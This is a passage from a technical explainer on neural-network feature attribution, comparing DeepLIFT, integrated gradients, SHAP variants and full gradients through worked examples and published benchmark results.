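Bias terms also account for the difference between DeepLIFT and relevance propagation. If a network has no bias terms and its activation functions return 0 at 0, an all-zero input sets every unit to zero. With that input as the baseline, the ratio above reduces to a(z)/z, which the epsilon rule uses, so DeepLIFT gives the same scores as that rule.

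DeepLIFT's scores can even depend on which layer a bias term is in. An example from Sundararajan and colleagues uses two networks that compute the same function:

A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1)

B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both networks compute the same total before the last ReLU when x₁ is at least 1, and both return zero when x₁ is below 1. The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1), and the scores are as follows.

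| Method | Network A (−1 in the second layer) | Network B (−1 in the first layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input, or the epsilon rule | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

DeepLIFT therefore violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues say the same of relevance propagation, but this is true of only some versions. The epsilon rule matches gradient times input on ReLU networks, so its scores depend only on the function the network computes. A version that leaves the bias terms out of the denominator gives the same two answers as DeepLIFT here, so it also violates the axiom.

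The rescale rule handles units that add up their inputs, but a worse problem arises in networks that also multiply signals together, as the gates of an LSTM (a network for sequences) do. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At (3, 1) the two factors are 2 and 1, so the output is 2, compared with 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Backpropagation through a product multiplies each factor's change by the other factor's current value. This credits each factor with the whole product, so the scores are (2, 2), which sum to 4 instead of 2. Integrated gradients changes both inputs together along the path and gives (1.33, 0.67), which sum to 2. On LSTM networks, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients and produced no meaningful results.

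### Checking the sum

A computer can't evaluate the slopes at every point of the path, so software averages them over m evenly spaced points. If the worked example uses four points, at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the path, the hidden unit is on at three of them. The estimated scores are (2.25, 1.5), which sum to 3.75 instead of 3.

Completeness has a practical use here, because the correct sum, f(x) − f(x′), takes only two runs of the network to compute. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to compare it with the sum of the scores and to increase m if the two disagree. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000 because it was highly nonlinear.

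A correct sum is good evidence that the numerical integration worked, although errors in different features can cancel out. It doesn't show whether the path or baseline was a good choice. The scores (1, 2) and (3, 0) from the two bent paths have the same correct sum as (1.8, 1.2), but the second feature scores higher in (1, 2) and the first scores higher in (3, 0).

Using more integration steps may not remove the noise from an attribution map, because extra steps only improve the approximation of the integral. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) lists that approximation as one of three proposed causes of the noise often seen in image maps, along with sharp curvature in the network's output and the choice of baseline.

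### What makes a good baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is near zero. The attribution scores then sum to roughly f(x), so the user can read them as shares of the output. In their chemistry example, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%. Percentages like these would mean little if the baseline already had a high output. In the worked example, the baseline's output is 1, so the attribution scores sum to 3 rather than the full output of 4.

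When every feature is zero, the first layer's output depends only on its bias terms, and the rest of the network depends only on that output and on further constants. For an all-zero baseline, the recommendation therefore amounts to choosing a baseline at which the bias terms and other constants have little effect on the network's output.

A low score isn't enough, however. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and the attributions could then reflect that picture as much as the input. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also ask for a baseline with no signal, such as a black image. Random noise would qualify too, but they expect black to show edges more cleanly. For text, they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with a vector of zeros. No word has that embedding,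 but training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a natural limit.

The worked example shows why the output at a baseline isn't enough to decide which baseline to use. The output is 1 at both (0, 0) and (2, 0). But on the path from (2, 0), the hidden unit is on throughout and the attribution scores are (1, 2), which reverses the order of the features.

If a network's output for a suitable baseline isn't neutral, training can change it. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, trained networks to predict whether a molecule binds to a protein. Their baseline was an input whose atom and atom-pair features were all zero. Each training batch of 99 examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 copies of the baseline labelled as binding and 33 labelled as not binding. Because the baseline had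 both labels equally often, the networks learned to predict 0.5 for it.

This differs from requiring a near-zero score, because McCloskey and colleagues wanted the baseline's output to be far from both a confident yes (1) and a confident no (0). The two criteria nearly coincide with a thousand classes, where a network with no preference gives each class a probability of 0.001, but not with two classes, where it gives each 0.5. Attributions measured from an output of 0.5 explain why the network's output is closer to yes or to no, and their sum is at most 0.5 in absolute value.

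The resulting maps helped find errors in the networks. McCloskey and colleagues labelled molecules by 16 known rules, so they knew which atoms should matter. One rule required a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring. The networks classified new molecules almost perfectly, but for several rules the maps highlighted the wrong atoms. Using one such map, the researchers added a carbon atom to a molecule that satisfied the three-part rule. The altered molecule still satisfied it, but the predicted probability of binding fell from 0.97 to 0.20. They found at least one such failure for every rule on which the maps had scored poorly.

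That is good evidence that the maps revealed faults in the networks and not just in the method. But the experiment didn't compare different baselines, so it can't show how much the neutral one helped. The approach also requires control over training, and users end up explaining a network that its makers adjusted to suit the explanation.

Hentschel argued in 2026 that the baseline should follow from the question asked, and that no input is neutral for all purposes. If the question is why a patient's predicted risk is higher than a healthy person's, a healthy blood pressure reading is a better baseline than zero. In the worked example, if we ask why the output is 4 rather than what it would have been with x₂ at zero, the baseline is (3, 0), and x₂ gets the entire difference of 2. If we ask the same about x₁, the baseline is (0, 1), and x₁ gets a difference of 3. These answers don't conflict,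 because they explain different differences. Where no single baseline suits the question, we can average over many instead.

### Path points that resemble no real input

The straight path from the reference input to the real input can pass through unrealistic inputs. A path from a black image to a photograph passes through dimmed copies of the photograph, which may be harmless. But a path from a zero vector to a sentence passes through embeddings that belong to no word, and a path from an empty molecule to a real one passes through molecules with fractional atoms. The network was not trained on such inputs, so its slopes there may be arbitrary, yet they count towards the score as much as the slopes near the real input.

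Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection against the Shapley value, which evaluates the network on points that combine some features of the input with others of the baseline. It also applies to their own method, though perhaps less strongly, because the straight path changes all the features together.

Several methods keep the integral but change the path. Blur integrated gradients (BlurIG) gradually blur the image instead of darkening it. Guided integrated gradients change the features with the smallest slopes first, to avoid regions where the network's output changes erratically. Manifold integrated gradients keep the path close to realistic images with a second network trained to generate them, so the explanation also depends on that network.

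Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) proposed FRInGe for image classifiers. It chooses the path based on the predictions along it. Its reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability, rather than an image. The idea comes from *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, which argues that a uniform baseline best meets the requirement that a baseline be uninformative.

The method first takes the square root of each class probability, which places every possible prediction on a sphere, and finds the shortest arc from the network's actual prediction to the uniform one. It then picks points along the arc and changes the image in small steps so that the network's prediction follows them. Limits on each step keep both the prediction and the image from changing too abruptly. Finally, the method adds up each pixel's slope times its change along the path, as integrated gradients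 do, and reverses the sign because the path started at the input.

An image can make a network undecided without looking any different to a person, which is the same problem as in the elephant and microscope example. FRInGe guards against this by penalising rough, speckled changes to the image. Versions without this penalty gave weaker results on the main measures for all six networks tested.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on ImageNet classifiers. The insertion test restores the pixels of a blurred image in the order of their rank in the attribution map. If the map is good, the class probability should rise early. The deletion test blurs the pixels in the same order, and the probability should fall early. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also checks whether the sizes of the attribution scores match the change in the network's confidence.

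| Network and test | Integrated gradients | BlurIG | FRInGe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, insertion (higher is better) | 0.415 | 0.563 | 0.492 |
| ResNet-18, deletion (lower is better) | 0.178 | 0.096 | 0.130 |
| ResNet-18, MAS insertion (higher is better) | 0.443 | 0.577 | 0.597 |
| Inception-v3, insertion (higher is better) | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.709 |
| Inception-v3, deletion (lower is better) | 0.271 | 0.174 | 0.240 |
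| Inception-v3, MAS insertion (higher is better) | 0.673 | 0.735 | 0.761 |

FRInGe beat ordinary integrated gradients in every row of the results table and had the best average MAS insertion score of the eleven methods on five of the six networks. BlurIG did better than FRInGe on plain insertion and deletion. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest this is partly because those tests blur the image, as BlurIG's path does. Small changes to the input disturbed FRInGe's maps less than integrated gradients' maps on two networks and more on the other four.

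These tests evaluate the finished maps, so they are only indirect evidence on the original objection. A path can produce a better pixel ranking without passing through more realistic images. FRInGe selects its intermediate images for their smoothness and the predictions they produce, and neither criterion makes an image resemble a photograph.

FRInGe also changes what completeness refers to. Its scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the image where the procedure ends, and the prediction for that image may not be uniform. Capping the size of each step usually made the sum more accurate but left the final prediction further from uniform. The scores can therefore sum correctly even when the path stops before reaching the uniform prediction that was meant to replace the baseline.

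## SHAP and expected gradients, which average over a background dataset

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) compares an input with a background dataset, usually a sample of the training data. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls the model's average output over this dataset the base value. The SHAP scores add up to the model's output for the input minus the base value.

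### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the earnings in a story about three men who are paid according to the best score any of them gets in a quiz. The men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they earn $5. If they join the team one at a time and the first man joins before the second, he adds $5 and the second adds nothing. If the second joins before the first, he adds $4 and the first adds $1. Each man's Shapley value is the average amount he adds over all the orders, which is $3 for the first man, $2 for the second and nothing for the third. People's answers agreed much better with these shares than with DeepLIFT's scores.

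The general formula needs a value v(S) for every subset S of the members. With d members, the share of member i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with the sum over all subsets S that leave out i

The first bracket is the fraction of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is what member i adds to the subset S. In any one order, the additions sum to the value of the full team minus the value of the empty one, so the shares, which average these additions over all orders, have the same sum.

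Lundberg and Lee justified the formula with a uniqueness theorem, claiming that only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, gives absent features nothing, and never lowers a feature's score when a change to the model raises or leaves unchanged what the feature adds to every subset. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives a counterexample showing that the theorem also needs the symmetry axiom. A method that adds the features in one fixed order meets all three conditions, but for the product x₁x₂x₃ with a baseline of zero it gives all the credit to the last feature.

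### Turning a network into a game

A network can't run with a feature missing, so someone has to decide what v(S) means. With a single baseline x′, v(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. For the worked example, ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 1 at (3, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), this takes four runs of the network:

f(0, 0) = 1, f(3, 0) = 2, f(0, 1) = 1, f(3, 1) = 4

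These are the outputs at the corners of the two bent paths in the previous section, which gave the scores (1, 2) and (3, 0). The Shapley scores are the average of these two pairs, (2, 1), whereas integrated gradients gave (1.8, 1.2).

*Rethink Baseline of Integrated Gradients from the Perspective of Shapley Value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between the Shapley value and integrated gradients with a square that has the baseline and the input at opposite corners. The Shapley value follows the edges, and integrated gradients follow the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if we cut each feature's change into m equal steps and treat every step as a separate player, the Shapley value approaches integrated gradients as m grows.

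SHAP computes these scores for every reference in the background dataset and averages them. Suppose the background is {(0, 0), (2, 2)}. The output at (2, 2) is 5, and the scores relative to that reference are (1, −2).

| Reference | Output there | Shapley scores | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | (2, 1) | (1.8, 1.2) |
| (2, 2) | 5 | (1, −2) | (1, −2) |
| Average of the two rows above | 3 | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.4, −0.4) |
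| The mean input, (1, 1), as a single baseline | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The base value is 3 and the output is 4, so SHAP divides a difference of only 1 among the inputs. The score of x₂ is negative even though raising x₂ never lowers the output. Relative to the reference with x₂ = 2, the actual value of 1 lowers the output by 2. Relative to the reference with x₂ = 0, it raises the output by only 1, because the hidden unit is off for part of the way from the reference to the input.

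### Where the bias terms go

For a linear model w·x + b, the SHAP scores are

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the mean of feature i over the background. The base value is w·μ + b, so b disappears from the scores and into the base value. For the flat-price model (50,000 plus 3,000 per square metre), suppose the background flats average 60 square metres. The base value is 230,000, and a flat of 80 square metres gets a score of 60,000 for its size. Lundberg and Lee print the base value of a linear model as b alone, which is right only if w·μ is zero, for example because every feature averages zero.

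The base value therefore combines the network's constants with the effect of typical features, so recovering b from it requires knowing the feature means.

As with integrated gradients, the output layer's bias term cancels but the hidden ones don't. In the worked example with baseline (0, 0), the Shapley scores are (2, 1) when the hidden bias term is −2, (0.5, 0.5) when it is −4, and (3, 2) when it is 0. Integrated gradients kept the two scores in the same ratio, but even a single hidden bias term can change the ratio of Shapley scores, because it determines which of the partly filled inputs turn the unit on.

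### Why the mean of the background is not enough

A user could save time by averaging the background first and using the result as a single baseline. For a linear model with independent filling, this gives the same scores. In the worked example it doesn't, as the last row of the table shows. The mean input is (1, 1), where the output is 2, but the average output over the background is 3. The input being explained also has x₂ = 1, so x₂ scores zero, which hides its effects relative to the two real references.

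Averaging the scores is correct because the Shapley formula is linear in v. If v(S) is an average over references, the scores are the average of those computed with each reference separately. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) states this as a theorem and uses it to correct the first version of DeepSHAP, which used the mean input as its only reference.

### Three ways to compute the scores

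A network with 20 features has about a million subsets, and with 100 references each subset takes 100 runs. Practical methods therefore approximate.

KernelSHAP works with any model. It computes v(S) for a sample of subsets and fits a linear function to the results, in which each feature present in S adds its own score to a constant φ₀. The fit minimises the squared errors, with the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

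for a subset S, where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a fit to all the subsets returns the Shapley values. For the empty set and the full set the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite and the fit must be exact there. This forces φ₀ to equal the base value and the scores to sum to the output minus the base value. Software imposes the two conditions directly or substitutes a very large weight.

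In the worked example with the baseline (0, 0), the scores must sum to 3, and the two remaining subsets have equal weights. Switching on x₁ alone adds 1 and switching on x₂ alone adds 0, which leaves 2 of the total to assign. Least squares splits this equally and returns the exact Shapley values, (2, 1). If the sample had missed the subset containing only x₂, the fit would have returned (1, 2), which has the same sum but the opposite ranking. A correct sum is therefore no evidence that KernelSHAP has sampled enough subsets, whereas a wrong sum for integrated gradients can indicate too few steps.

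DeepSHAP is specific to neural networks and much faster. It runs DeepLIFT's backward pass once for each reference and averages the results (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*). In the worked example, DeepLIFT gives (1.8, 1.2) and (1, −2) for the two references, so DeepSHAP gives (1.4, −0.4) instead of the Shapley scores (1.5, −0.5). A larger background would not remove this error, because DeepLIFT only approximates the Shapley value even for a single reference. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) therefore classes both methods as biased estimators.

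Like DeepLIFT's scores, DeepSHAP's can depend on how the network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a product of three features, all 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, then multiplies by x₃, applying the Shapley value layer by layer gives scores of ¼, ¼ and ½. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, the scores are ½, ¼ and ¼. The Shapley value gives each feature ⅓ when applied to the whole function at once.

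Expected gradients average integrated gradients over the background, which in the worked example also gives (1.4, −0.4). Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, combined the average over references and the average along each path into one:

φᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))]

The algorithm draws a reference x′ from the background and a position α between 0 and 1, computes the gradient at that point, multiplies it by x − x′, and averages the results over many draws. In the worked example, a single draw gives (0, 0) with probability 0.2, (3, 2) with probability 0.3 and (1, −2) with probability 0.5. None of these is close to the answer, and their sums are 0, 5 and −1 instead of 1. Only the average over many draws is right, so here the sum does help show whether the user has taken enough draws.

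Erion and colleagues designed expected gradients for use during training. They penalised networks for undesirable attributions, such as maps that change abruptly between neighbouring pixels. Integrated gradients would have needed hundreds of extra gradients at every training step, whereas expected gradients needed only one random sample per step because the errors average out over training. When used to explain models, expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 synthetic benchmarks, mostly by narrow margins.

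### Should the filled-in values depend on the features that are present?

So far, SHAP has filled the absent features from the background without regard to the ones that are present. For a patient aged 80, it may fill in the blood pressure of a child. This is interventional filling. Conditional filling would instead take the blood pressure from patients of about 80, and define v(S) as the average output over inputs that share the features in S:

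v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The two definitions agree when the features are independent. They also have the same base value, since with no features present there is nothing to condition on. The choice between them therefore affects how the total is divided among the features, but not how much of the constant terms the base value absorbs.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by filling in missing features from their distribution conditional on the known ones, then assumed independent features to make the calculation practical. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue on causal grounds that the approximation is the right definition. Even if age and blood pressure are related in the world, the numbers that enter a network are separate causes of its output. To find the effect of one of them, we set it to a value and leave the distribution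 of the others unchanged. Conditioning on it would change that distribution too, and the feature would get credit for the others' effects.

Their example has two features that are each 0 or 1 and always equal, and a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the base value is ½. Interventional filling gives the scores (½, 0), while conditional filling gives (¼, ¼) because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Sundararajan and Najmi observed the same effect in a model of diabetes progression, where conditional filling gave nonzero scores to the 7 of 10 features that the model didn't use. They point out that someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude from such scores that it does.

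Conditional filling also needs data that often don't exist. If no other example in the dataset shares an exact value with the input, fixing any one feature leaves only the input. The first feature in the ordering then gets the whole difference, and averaging over orderings gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. If we add the input (3, 1) to the background {(0, 0), (2, 2)} in the worked example, the base value becomes 3.33 and conditional filling gives both features 0.33. Accepting examples that are merely close avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores then depended on how close an example had to be.

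The best argument for conditional filling is that interventional filling combines features from different examples, which can produce the unrealistic inputs discussed in the previous section. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested this on artificial data with known correct explanations. In an ordinary example, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five were readings of the opposite value. A tree-based detector identified every outlier correctly, and an explanation counted as right if the first five features had the five highest scores. Interventional filling was wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional filling was wrong far less often. Interventional filling made these errors because mixing readings of 0 with readings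 of 1 creates new outliers.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, then adjusted a copy to suppress its dependence on the person's sex. The copy made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, yet under interventional filling the overall score for sex fell to zero. Under conditional filling, the two networks had similar explanations. An auditor who cares about how a model treats real people has reason to prefer conditional filling, because the copy could still infer sex from other features. But because conditional filling gives the two networks similar explanations, its scores are useless for finding out which features the copy reads.

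Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, propose that the choice should depend on the purpose of the explanation. In one experiment, about loan applicants who want to know what to change, they reset each applicant's features to their means, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The model was a logistic regression, whose log odds are linear in the features, so a feature's interventional score is exactly the amount by which resetting it changes the log odds. The experiment shows that interventional scores fit this purpose, but that equality made the result almost inevitable.

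In the other experiment, on discovery, Chen and colleagues simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Conditional scores spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did. But interventional scores did about as well on a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating the conditional scores took six hours.

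Chen and colleagues conclude that interventional filling is best for most uses of explanation methods, where the aim is to explain the model itself. That fits the purpose of an attribution map, though it doesn't address the objection that spliced inputs can make a network misbehave. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of filling method as a source of controversy.

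### How many references are enough

The SHAP software's documentation suggests using 100 randomly drawn training examples as the background. Yuan, Liu and colleagues tested that advice in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), using a network that predicts deaths in intensive care from variables such as age and heart rate. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 different backgrounds and explained the same 13,476 admissions with each. Increasing the background size from 100 to 1,000 cut the variance of the scores by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable.

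The variable rankings were harder to stabilise. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into quarters and measured how well the order of neighbouring variables matched between two backgrounds, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Background size | Average | Top quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
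| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

A looser measure, based only on whether the same variables fall in the same quarter, rose from 0.87 to 0.92. So 100 references were enough to tell important variables from unimportant ones, but 1,000 were too few to determine their exact order. The study used one dataset and one network.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, looked at individual predictions, where the feature ranking matters to the person concerned. They explained models on four datasets with 100 references and repeated each explanation with five different backgrounds. In one case, a model confidently refused a loan. The first run attributed the refusal to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run on the same model and applicant attributed it to three different features: savings, checking account status and credit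 history.

Some of that disagreement may come from the sampling of feature subsets rather than from the background. The loan data have 16 features and thus 65,536 subsets, of which KernelSHAP sampled at most 1,024, and Hwang and colleagues could not hold that sample fixed between runs. When they replaced random references with cluster centres, the scores became steadier but sometimes differed sharply from those computed with the full training set. Cluster centres define a different background, so the method may be accurately estimating a different quantity. Computing time rises in proportion to the size of the background. Even with 100 references, explaining 9,000 predictions on one of the datasets took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

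### Which references to choose

Using a large random sample as the background explains precisely why a prediction differs from the average over everyone in the data. Chen, Lundberg and Lee show how the choice of background changes the explanation, using a network that predicts death within 15 years. When a 74-year-old man is compared with the general population, age and sex dominate the explanation. When he is compared with other older men, sex no longer contributes, age matters less and his physical activity matters much more, because he is active for his age. Chen and colleagues recommend clustering people by features that nobody can change, such as age and sex, and using the person's own cluster as the background.

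In their ablation test, scores computed against the cluster of older men did better than those computed against the general population. But the test hid features by replacing them with their averages among older men, which favours scores measured against that group. The result confirms that each background gives scores for a different comparison. A background can also be chosen deliberately to hide a feature's influence, and *RelShap* (2026) warns that manipulated or heavily skewed background data can substantially distort SHAP explanations.

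*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing a background to answer the common question of why an output differs from the average output. The outputs for an ordinary background have the right average, but each may be far from it, as in the worked example, where outputs of 1 and 5 give the base value of 3. Hentschel instead selects training examples whose predictions are close to the average, then adjusts the selection slightly until their mean prediction matches it as nearly as possible.

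Baselines with the same output can give different scores, as (0, 0) and (2, 0) did for integrated gradients. Hentschel therefore rejects single artificial baselines and uses many real examples, so that the data determine which neutral inputs count most.

Selecting neutral examples as references can shift the scores in ways a user may not expect. Hentschel's artificial test uses the function (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, with both features scattered around zero. The average output is 2, but the output at the mean input is only 1. Typical inputs reach an output of 2 partly through a raised x₂, so the neutral examples have a higher x₂ than the population. Over a million inputs, the average score was 0.62 for x₁ and −0.56 for x₂. Both averages would be zero with the whole population as background. An input with an ordinary x₂ therefore gets a negative score for it, which makes sense only if the reader knows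 what the references were.

Hentschel also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and compared backgrounds of 100 images. The neutral background's mean prediction differed from the overall average by 0.16 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.27 for a random sample. Drawing new random samples changed the scores by about 10% of their typical size, and the ten most important pixels overlapped by 92%. The neutral background doesn't vary, because the rule always selects the same images from the same data and network. Any fixed background is equally repeatable, even a single black image, so repeatability isn't evidence that the scores are better. SHAP also still splices the neutral examples with the input, and the spliced inputs may be neither neutral nor realistic.

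## Full gradients, which give bias terms their own share

SHAP's base value mixes a network's constants with the effect of typical inputs. Full gradients, which Srinivas and Fleuret introduced in 2019, separate the two. They use no reference inputs and assign a score to each bias term as well as each feature.

### The identity and its proof

The method treats each bias term as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Write f(x; b) for the output of a ReLU network with input x and bias terms b, and multiply x and all the bias terms by the same positive number k. Each unit in the first layer now has k times its old total. Because ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z), it also passes on k times its old activation. The same then happens in every later layer, so

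f(kx; kb) = k · f(x; b)

Differentiate both sides with respect to k and set k to 1. The right side becomes f(x; b). By the chain rule, the left side becomes each feature times its slope plus each bias term times its slope:

f(x; b) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

The first sum is gradient times input. The second is the effective bias, b(x), split into one share for each bias term. Full gradients therefore leave the feature scores of gradient times input unchanged and add the bias shares that it omits.

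In the worked example, ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 1 at (3, 1), a small increase in either bias term raises the output by the same amount, so both bias terms have a slope of 1. The features get 3 and 2, the hidden bias term gets −2 and the output's bias term gets 1. These add up to the output, 3 + 2 − 2 + 1 = 4.

The epsilon rule of relevance propagation gave the same four numbers. A peer reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper pointed out that several earlier papers had treated bias terms as inputs, and that the new idea was to extend this to other constants in the network.

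Within one linear region, the slopes and bias shares stay constant, and together they are enough to recover the output. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map with a single score per feature can both stay constant within a region and recover the output. The drawback is that the slopes and bias shares jump at the border between regions. At (0, 0.99), the hidden unit in the example is off, and the output's bias term gets the whole output of 1. At (0, 1.01), the output is 1.02, but x₂ now gets 2.02 and the hidden bias term gets −2. The same reviewer found such jumps unintuitive and doubted that constancy within a region was desirable.

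The decomposition can also start at a layer above the input. Grabska-Barwińska shows that the output equals the activations of any one layer times their slopes, plus the shares of all the bias terms above that layer. A deep network therefore has many exact decompositions, and exactness alone is no reason to prefer the one that starts at the pixels.

### Implicit bias terms

Many networks contain constants that nobody lists as bias terms. Batch normalisation subtracts an average from each unit's total, divides by a measure of spread, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. After training, the average and the variance are fixed numbers, so the layer multiplies its input by a constant and adds

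β − γ · average / √(variance + ε)

If the scale is 1, the average is 3 and the spread is 0.5, the layer adds −6 even though its learned shift is 0. Srinivas and Fleuret call such a constant an implicit bias term. They found that implicit terms were often much larger than explicit ones in practical networks, so a decomposition that counted only the explicit terms could miss most of the constant part.

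Smooth activation functions also produce implicit bias terms. A tanh unit with a total of 2 has an activation of 0.96 and a slope of 0.07. The slope times the total is 0.14, and the remaining 0.82 of the activation becomes an implicit bias term. For a ReLU, the remainder is always zero.

With this extension the sum is exact for any activation function, but only because the implicit bias term is defined as what remains after the slope terms are subtracted. The tanh function returns 0 at 0, so it adds no constant of its own. The 0.82 arises because the unit's total is 2, and that total may come entirely from the features. In a network with smooth activations, a large bias share can therefore come from the input rather than from any bias parameter.

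### Saturation without a baseline

To discuss saturation, Srinivas and Fleuret return to the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the plain gradient gave x a score of zero. Full gradients also give x a score of zero, and they attribute the whole output of 1 to the constant outside the ReLU and none to the constant inside it.

Integrated gradients gave x a score of 1 with a baseline of 0, but the score would be 4 with a baseline of −3 and 0 with a baseline of 1. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that crediting the network's parameters is better because it doesn't require choosing a baseline.

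Full gradients give a consistent attribution, but it doesn't show that the output depends on x being large enough to keep the unit off. Like gradient times input, full gradients score x as if the network returned 1 for every input.

### Turning bias shares into a picture

A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image, and each filter adds the same bias term at every position. The bias term has a separate share at each position because the slope of the output with respect to the filter's total varies across positions. The shares of one filter form a grid, called a channel, that lines up with the image.

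The FullGrad map adds these grids to the map of gradient times input:

map = ψ(x · ∂f/∂x) + Σ ψ(bias shares of one channel), summed over all channels of all convolutional layers

The function ψ takes absolute values, rescales each grid so that its smallest value is 0 and its largest is 1, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The shares would sum exactly to the output without ψ, but after these steps the map's sum has no particular meaning. For example, a channel with shares of 0.01 and 0.02 and one with shares of −10 and 20 both end up with values of 0 and 1. Grabska-Barwińska adds that deeper layers usually have more channels and coarser grids, so counting every channel equally favours low-resolution evidence.

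The map also omits the bias terms of dense layers, whose units have no position in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret criticise slope-based maps for ignoring the output layer's bias term, which affects the output but none of the slopes. The same criticism applies to the FullGrad map when a classifier ends in a dense layer.

Keeping the signs would cause a different problem, which the reviewer illustrated with the function 10 − ReLU(b − x). If b is 5 and x is 2, the output is 7, and the shares are 2 for x, −5 for b and 10 for the outer constant. Raising x raises the output, but if we draw the −5 at the position of x, that position shows −3 and x appears to lower the output.

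Taking absolute values avoids this error but introduces another. For any x above −10, ReLU(x + 10) − 10 equals x. Its bias shares are 10 and −10, which cancel in the exact sum but add together when their absolute values are taken. A second reviewer asked whether the explanation changes when someone merges a batch normalisation layer with the neighbouring convolution, which doesn't change the function. The total of the bias shares stays the same, but the map can change because the absolute value of a sum can differ from the sum of absolute values. FullGrad maps therefore depend partly on how the constants are arranged in the network.

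In Srinivas and Fleuret's VGG-16 example, no single layer's bias map outlines the object well, but the combined map does. In Grabska-Barwińska's picture of a gazelle, the bias shares of VGG-16's last convolutional layer were strongest around the edges of the image, far from the animal, which is a reason for caution about the individual layers. *LibraGrad* (2024) applies FullGrad, and a variant that adds each layer's activations, to vision transformers.

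### How FullGrad maps did in tests

Srinivas and Fleuret tested the maps on ImageNet with a VGG-16 network that used batch normalisation. They first tried turning the highest-ranked pixels black, but several methods did about as well as random removal, probably because scattered black pixels create sharp edges that disrupt the network's predictions. They then blacked out the lowest-ranked pixels instead and measured how much the score of the predicted class changed, as a fraction of its original value. FullGrad did best, with a smaller change than plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Grad-CAM (which maps the activations of a late layer).

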